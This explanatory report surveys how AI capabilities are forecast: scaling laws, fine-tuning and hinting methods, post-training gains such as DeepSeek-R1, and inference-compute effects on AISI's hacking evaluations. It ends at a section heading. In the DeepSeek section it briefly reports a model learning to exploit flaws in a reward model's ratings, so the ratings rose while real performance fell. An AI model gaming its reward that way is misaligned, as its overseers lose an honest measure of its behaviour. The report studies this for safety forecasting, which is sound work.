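Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though a model only has to prefer the right option. To trace how the predictability is lost, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families on a dozen benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. When they used the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

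Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly over three wrong answers, it gets the question right, but if it puts all 60% on one of them, it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong answer too, and these can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct answer. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong answers can change the results without cancelling out. The Brier score doesn't remove it either, although it helps with the apparent jumps that the last section described.

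In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models produced a clean curve while another's produced a curve that changed direction. The groups had trained on some of the same data, but one had offered fewer answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. The 39% figure applies to one collection of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may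 overcome these difficulties. Still, a developer who finds a good scaling law for one task has little reason to assume the next task will have one.

### Predicting the score directly

Krajewski's group, at Apple, argues that much of the trouble comes from the detour through the loss, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. They fit a power law to the score itself:

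−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the score adjusted for guessing, so zero means chance and one means perfect. This formula produces an S-shaped curve without a separate step. If α is 0.2, for instance, a score of 1% would rise to 5%, 16%, 31% and 48% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted their law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a science quiz to 5.6 points on GSM8K. In a direct comparison, their law's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, while those from two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7.

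These predictions are accurate, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The team fitted the law only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so it has the same blind spot as OpenAI's method. The law also holds only for a fixed training recipe. When the researchers trained models on general web text alone, they performed at chance on code and mathematics, which the curves from the original data mixture would not have predicted.

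### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

The hardest and most important case for safety is predicting an ability that no existing model has. Two groups have found ways to get useful information from models that score no better than chance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability show up in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it show up in weaker models still. They describe a score that stays flat and then climbs with a bent line:

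score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

A model's score on the task stays flat until its pretraining loss falls below a certain level, where the ability appears. To predict that level, researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, record how the level shifts, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

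The researchers fitted the method to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which performed at chance, and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the point at which models begin to beat chance using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, they needed models trained with about half.

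At the scale of the largest models, an error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to a very large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none. They predicted that the ability would appear after the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data. They also caution that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

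A newer method makes the test easier instead of changing the model. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a model varying amounts of help with each problem. They may show it the opening of a correct solution, or the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. Alternatively, they let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. They do this by adding the raw scores behind the teacher's token probabilities to the model's own:

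combined = model + H × teacher

H is the level of help, and zero means none. On GSM8K without help, models from a series called Delphi scored close to zero until training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. When the researchers showed them solutions with half the words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so one formula could cover both:

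score = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

F is the floor where weak models sit, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. The researchers fit the formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the size they want to predict. Using models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across all the model families and benchmarks they report.

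This is the strongest result so far for abilities that small models lack, but it depends on favourable conditions. Of five model families, only Delphi had been designed as a series for studying scale. Chance in training also mattered. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several random seeds for most of the smaller sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, but for some dangerous tasks nobody has one or should write one down.

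### What other people will get out of a model

All these methods assume that one developer trains both the small and the large models in the same way. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead look at what thousands of people have achieved with different methods. They plotted the scores of about 7,000 models, most of which someone had trained further after pretraining, against the pretraining compute of the original model, and drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models fall on or below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test, and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

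To see whether the curves last, the team fitted them to the models of one period, usually three months, and checked them against the next. On four of the six tasks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, new models exceeded the curve more often than they should have. The change over the whole period was enormous. The team estimates that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems, while on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they went from 15% to 52%. (Some of this may reflect more pretraining, since the number of parameters doesn't determine the compute.)

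The stability is less impressive than it first appears. In the same test, a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues also compared the periods only over the range of compute they shared, so they tested whether a curve still holds a few months later, not whether it extends to larger models. The curve is also not a ceiling, because it leaves out the top 2% by design and a new training method can move it.

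### Averages and single abilities

Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on any one task, because the irregularities partly cancel out. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. That model scored 136.6, and adding 14 points a year gives 161 in June 2026. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161 that month.

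The trend line had reached about 167 by November 2026, but Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about half a year ahead of the trend. Epoch AI also found that growth had sped up by 90% in April 2024, so anyone extending the earlier trend from that point would have underestimated the next two years of progress by nearly half. Because the index tracks progress over time, developers can't use it to predict what a model trained with a particular amount of compute will be able to do.

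Single abilities can improve much faster than the index. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 88%. The index rose by only 7 points between Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, and Fable 5. A high index score also doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

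### Which forecasts can support a safety decision

Underestimating a model's capabilities can do much more harm than overestimating them. A developer who wrongly expects a model to be good at cyberattacks spends money on security too early, but one who wrongly expects it to be harmless may leave the weights poorly protected, or release them and be unable to take them back. Developers therefore need a more reliable forecast to justify skipping a precaution than to justify taking one.

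Developers can forecast a larger model's loss accurately enough to check whether training is going to plan, but they can't tell from the loss which abilities the model will have. They can usefully forecast its score on a specific task if small models already succeed at it sometimes, the training recipe stays the same, and the new model uses no more than about ten times the compute of the largest model the forecast is based on. At a hundred times the compute, they should allow for much larger errors. When small models fail a task completely, developers can fine-tune them or give them hints to get early warning of the ability. If either method indicates that the next model will reach a dangerous level of ability, developers have good reason to prepare before training starts.

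Neither method can establish that a larger model will be safe. Fine-tuning has predicted new abilities only in models using two to four times as much compute, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried hinting on safety tests. Curves like those of Zhang's group can give someone deciding whether to release a model's weights a low estimate of what other people will soon achieve with them. The trend in the Epoch index can help in planning how often to test, but it cannot rule out a particular danger.

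Most of these forecasts also predict the score under one set of test conditions. The Apple group's law, for example, applies to a model straight from pretraining, so a developer who relies on it has to add a margin for gains from later training.

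## How much does training after pretraining add?

Post-training can multiply a model's score on competition mathematics while hardly changing its score on general knowledge. It has also been far cheaper than pretraining where developers have published their costs.

### Imitation, and trial and error

Developers use two main methods to train a model after pretraining. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example answers that show the behaviour the developer wants, and the model trains on them in the same way as in pretraining. The model learns by imitation, so the quality of the examples limits the result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that human solutions often don't show the writer checking a step or reconsidering an approach, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either.

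Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its own answers, so it doesn't need example answers. For some tasks, a simple program can do the scoring, by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company did it. The model attempts each question 16 times. A correct attempt earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0 (there is also a reward for using the right format). The training program then compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

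advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. It then moves on to new questions. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from the question.

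### One base model before and after

DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate. The results date from January 2025, and newer models do much better, but this is still one of the best-documented comparisons of a single base model before and after reasoning training.

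The first product, R1-Zero, had no supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,400 training steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, so some of the gain comes from the extra computing that longer answers use. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work, but attempts that included checking were more often correct, so the training made checking more common.

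R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was poor at following instructions. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to the result.
3. It fine-tuned V3-Base again, on about 600,000 correct solutions generated by the model from the second stage and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
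4. It finished with more reinforcement learning, this time adding rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

The first stage alone produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59% on AIME. The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that the company had already made from the same base:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
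| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions about format) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The largest gains came on tasks like those DeepSeek had rewarded. Testing repairs to real software takes a long time, so the company did little reinforcement learning on such work, and the score for it rose by only seven points. The MMLU score barely changed. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of about 7,000 models. On knowledge tests, models straight from pretraining came close to the best scores anyone had achieved with the same pretraining compute, but they fell far short in mathematics and following instructions.

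The comparison with V3 probably understates what reasoning training added. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier model in the R1 series (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), so V3 already had some of that benefit. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is a better measure because it starts from the base model.

Reinforcement learning is harder to extend to tasks that no program can check. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek used ratings from a second model trained to predict which of two answers was better. When this training went on too long, the ratings kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the main model had learned to exploit flaws in the ratings. DeepSeek therefore used these ratings only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

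### What the added training cost

DeepSeek reports training compute in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and all but about 124,000 of those hours went on pretraining. R1-Zero took another 101,000, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. These three steps total 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3.

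GPU-hours do not convert exactly into FLOP. Epoch AI put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, but by DeepSeek's figures it used only 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Headline figures also leave out a good deal of computing, such as DeepSeek's trials on a smaller model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, explains that its developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning gives little guidance on choosing them.

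Post-training's share of compute has also grown since 2024, when Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1%. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that reinforcement learning for another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, took three weeks on 512 chips. That was 258,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as R1-Zero's. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate, reasoning training would soon have made up most of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes to the company's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

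### Measuring the gain in training compute

Ten points on one test may represent much more progress than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the improvement:

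compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then makes an improvement that makes C′ five times C. The model now performs like an unimproved one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in some laws, although the developer has used hardly any more compute.

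Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They looked through published results for small models with an improvement that had beaten larger models without it. Google, for example, had trained its PaLM models further on scientific papers, taking care to preserve the formulas, and called the result Minerva. The version with 8 billion parameters beat the original PaLM with 540 billion on two hard benchmarks. The larger model had taken 67 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 67. These are their estimates for four kinds of further training:

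| Further training | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and human ratings of following instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 in human preference, over 130 on three benchmarks, none on many others | 0.3% |
| Scientific papers with formulas preserved (Minerva) | over 67 on two hard benchmarks, about 5 on two easier ones | 10% |
| Detailed answers from a larger model (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% |
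| The model's own checked solutions to programming puzzles | over 22 | 0.04% |

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023, and the largest figures are the least reliable. InstructGPT's 3,900 is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is what its training aimed to increase. The largest PaLM had too little training data for its size, which inflates any gain measured against it. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve instead of comparing pairs of models, Minerva's gain on one benchmark came out at 1,700, or 1.2 million if the model also took a vote among many answers. They considered some of these estimates implausible. A very high number can simply mean that more pretraining hardly helps on that task. It is also unsafe to multiply the gains from several improvements, because the second probably adds less once the first is in place.

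Reasoning models arrived after that study. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%, a compute-equivalent gain of about 9. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. These gains include the benefit of reasoning for longer before answering. In the Anthropic models, which can run with or without long reasoning, training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of roughly 3 from each.

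These numbers are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base, and it had too few DeepSeek models to make an estimate for R1. Epoch's later essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the pace of improvement in post-training as an open problem. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection, such as those for working out where a photograph was taken or for writing fiction. Forecasters therefore cannot add one standard margin for post-training to a base model's predicted score. The margin should be at least a factor of ten in compute for mathematics and programming, but it can be close to nothing for factual knowledge.

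### New abilities or more reliable ones?

DeepSeek attributed much of R1's results to its base model, V3-Base, concluding that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. On this view, it could already produce good solutions occasionally, and reinforcement learning made them common.

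In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On a set of technical problems also called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version, with 128 attempts at each. The team also followed one model through training. Its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

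Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while reducing the share of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set, and training raises that chance to 80% on 70% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. The single-attempt score rises from 5% to 56%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model can't solve more than 70%.

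Lucky guesses could produce the same result, since the answer to a mathematics problem is often a small number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 easy word problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found one for five of six hard AIME problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

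Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was itself likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems a model could solve. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time made a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not expand the range of problems it could solve. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do so.

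*ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (2025) argued that models can find genuinely new solutions if the training lasts long enough and includes unfamiliar kinds of task. This is hard to test on published models, because nobody outside the developer knows what data they were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem required a known number of arithmetic operations, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

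In pretraining, the models saw only problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, they sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems as short as those from pretraining, the single-attempt score rose but the score with 128 attempts did not, which is what Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the score with 128 attempts rose by up to 42% when the training used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well.

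This explains much of the disagreement. The pretraining data of ordinary language models covers standard mathematics and programming thoroughly, so reinforcement learning adds little beyond reliability. It can teach a model to do tasks that are slightly too hard for it, because some attempts succeed and can be rewarded. The model also needs a little pretraining on the subject. A second experiment put the same kinds of problem in a new setting, with different objects and places. Reinforcement learning taught the models to apply their skills there if at least 1% of the pretraining data had consisted of simple problems from that setting, but failed if the share was 0.1% or zero. The models were tiny by current standards and trained on only one kind of task, so these percentages may not hold for frontier models.

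### How small improvements reach longer problems

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers an explanation of how a model can go beyond its starting point without learning a new kind of step. Small improvements at each step compound over a long solution, as they do in the all-or-nothing scores discussed earlier. A model that is right 70% of the time on each step will complete a 30-step solution only about twice in 100,000 attempts. At 95%, it succeeds about one time in five. Training on short problems can produce that improvement, so problems that were out of reach in practice become solvable.

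Experiments on combining skills partly support this account. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with new structures, though they remained weak on some structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the second depends on the answer to the first. Training on these pairs helped with chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 74%, compared with 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they do not show whether the base model could have solved the same chains given many more attempts.

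Training after pretraining has also had clear failures. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, often scoring 69% or more on each, but did not reliably combine them. On problems that required a new strategy, their scores stayed close to zero in most cases.

Average scores can hide gains from training when a model also loses the ability to solve some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some that a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and as training continued the losses increasingly hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had got wrong eight times out of eight, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training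 on problems that it often solved could lower the score. Eight failures do not show that a problem is impossible for a model, since one with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on harder problems as the model improves can take it beyond the base model.

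Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. It treats them as direct evidence that training builds new abilities, but the model may already have had the features and only started using them for reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent their own arithmetic errors and concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs the models produce but leaves those internal representations largely unchanged.

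The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus between the two camps that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. The survey also cites a proof that common methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But language models give almost every possible text some probability, so "never" usually means "not within the number of attempts someone would pay for". Whether reinforcement learning has created an ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allowed the base model.

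### What tests of the base model could find

If capability means success at a stated rate under stated conditions, post-training adds to it whether it teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. A model that breaks into a network on 80% of its attempts is more dangerous than one that succeeds on 1%, even if both have the skill. The distinction still matters because it determines how much warning a developer can get before reinforcement learning begins.

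Where reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common, a tester could find the ability in the base model with enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts would need about 3,000. This takes few resources if answers can be checked automatically. A thousand attempts by V3-Base at each of the 30 AIME problems, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, would take at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of its training compute.

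This kind of test works less well for many of the abilities that worry governments. No program can tell whether instructions for making a biological weapon would work, and experts cannot read thousands of attempts at every task. Long tasks are also hard to test this way. If a model completes a 30-step solution twice in 100,000 attempts, testers would need more than 100,000 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing one success, even though better training could make it succeed one time in five. In such cases, testers can learn more by measuring how reliable the model is at each step, or by giving it some reinforcement learning on similar but harmless tasks and seeing how quickly it improves.

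Tests of the finished model can also miss capabilities. If reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, as Yue and colleagues found, the finished model will fail at some tasks that the base model can occasionally do. DeepSeek published the weights of both V3-Base and R1, so anyone can use whichever version does better on a given task.

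## How much does a model gain from computing longer on a task?

People can get better results from a finished model by paying for more computing on each task, which doesn't add to the model's training total. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this effect on hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability* (2026). When AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours.

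A user can devote the extra computing to one long attempt, many separate attempts, or a search that builds on the most promising partial solutions.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes text through a fixed series of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, so it performs 126 rounds of computation to produce each token, however hard the question is. If it writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers, each token becomes input for the next, and the chain of computation can be a thousand times as long.

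Suppose five cups stand in a row, someone rearranges them n times, and the task is to find the final order. A person would follow the rearrangements one by one. A model that has to answer at once must combine them all within its fixed number of layers, and computer scientists widely believe that no transformer can do this for every n. If the model instead writes down the order after each move, each step is easy.

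Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of intermediate tokens. They showed that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. For an input of n tokens, this gives:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
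|---|---|
| None | Only those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Also any that need only a fixed number of internal states, such as following the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for models that round every number to a fixed precision, as real chips do. With T intermediate tokens, such a model can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on several kinds of problem. On those involving rearrangements, repeated squaring and the evaluation of logic circuits, models that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers, while models that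 answered directly needed many layers or failed.

The proofs that direct answers are limited assume a model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and they depend on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the usual architecture. Both groups prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

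The theory still matters for testing, because a model allowed too few tokens may be unable to solve a problem in general, whatever its weights are. With enough tokens, this obstacle disappears. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer with no limit on its intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine, so the theory provides no ceiling that a regulator could use.

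### Many attempts at the same task

A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (its pass@100). But a user who can't recognise the correct answer and picks one of the 100 at random still has only a 1% chance of being right. Even with a checker that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, about half the accepted answers will be wrong, because wrong answers are 99 times as common as correct ones.

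Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer among the attempts. This kind of voting works well when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If there are two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If the model chooses the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time, and adding more attempts makes it less accurate.

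*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. If every bug had been equally hard for the model, 30 attempts would have fixed over 99% of them. The gain was slower because the model had a good chance of fixing some bugs and a tiny chance of fixing others.

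Across several tasks, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts often followed a simple curve:

−ln(share solved) = a/k^b

The Apple group used the same form to relate scores to training compute. If the curve passes through the two SWE-bench figures, b is about 0.21, and another tenfold increase, to 2,500 attempts, would raise the share from 56% to about 70%. Models can achieve these gains on code because a program can run the tests. Where no automatic checker was available, choosing answers by voting or by another model's ratings stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

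An early example is OpenAI's o3, which was tested in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. The score rose by an average of only 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computing.

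Search can take far less computation than repeating the whole task if a checker can judge unfinished work. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each step right 20% of the time. About one in ten million complete attempts will succeed. If a reliable checker can judge each step, the model needs only about five tries per step on average, or 50 tries for the whole task. Agents can do something similar without search software when they run a program, read the error message and correct the faulty line.

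### Scores at different token budgets

AISI and Irregular, a security company, ran the tests that first suggested that common limits were too low for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how they gave recent models 10 to 50 times the usual budget. When a conversation grew too long for the model to take in, software condensed the earlier parts. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of points with every doubling of the tokens:

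success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

If each doubling of tokens adds five percentage points, raising the success rate from 40% to 60% takes 16 times as many tokens, and raising it from 40% to 80% takes 256 times as many. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. An average run with the 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10, and the most expensive run cost less than $60.

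Task length helps explain why the curve rises so steadily. In hacking and software engineering, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The number of tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long requires about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets models solve another group of longer tasks. There was a lot of variation around this trend, and AISI has not tested it in other fields.

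Larger token budgets matter most for long attacks. One of AISI's simulated corporate networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the user. The best run in that study completed 22 steps. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since completed the whole attack, but no model has done so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

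The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the length of hacking task that the best ones could complete grew about 60% faster when AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI has kept the lower limit for its long-running trend because, without it, the models succeed so often on its short tasks that it cannot calculate a maximum length. The lower limit is reasonable for comparing models, but it understates what they can do.

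### One long attempt or several short ones

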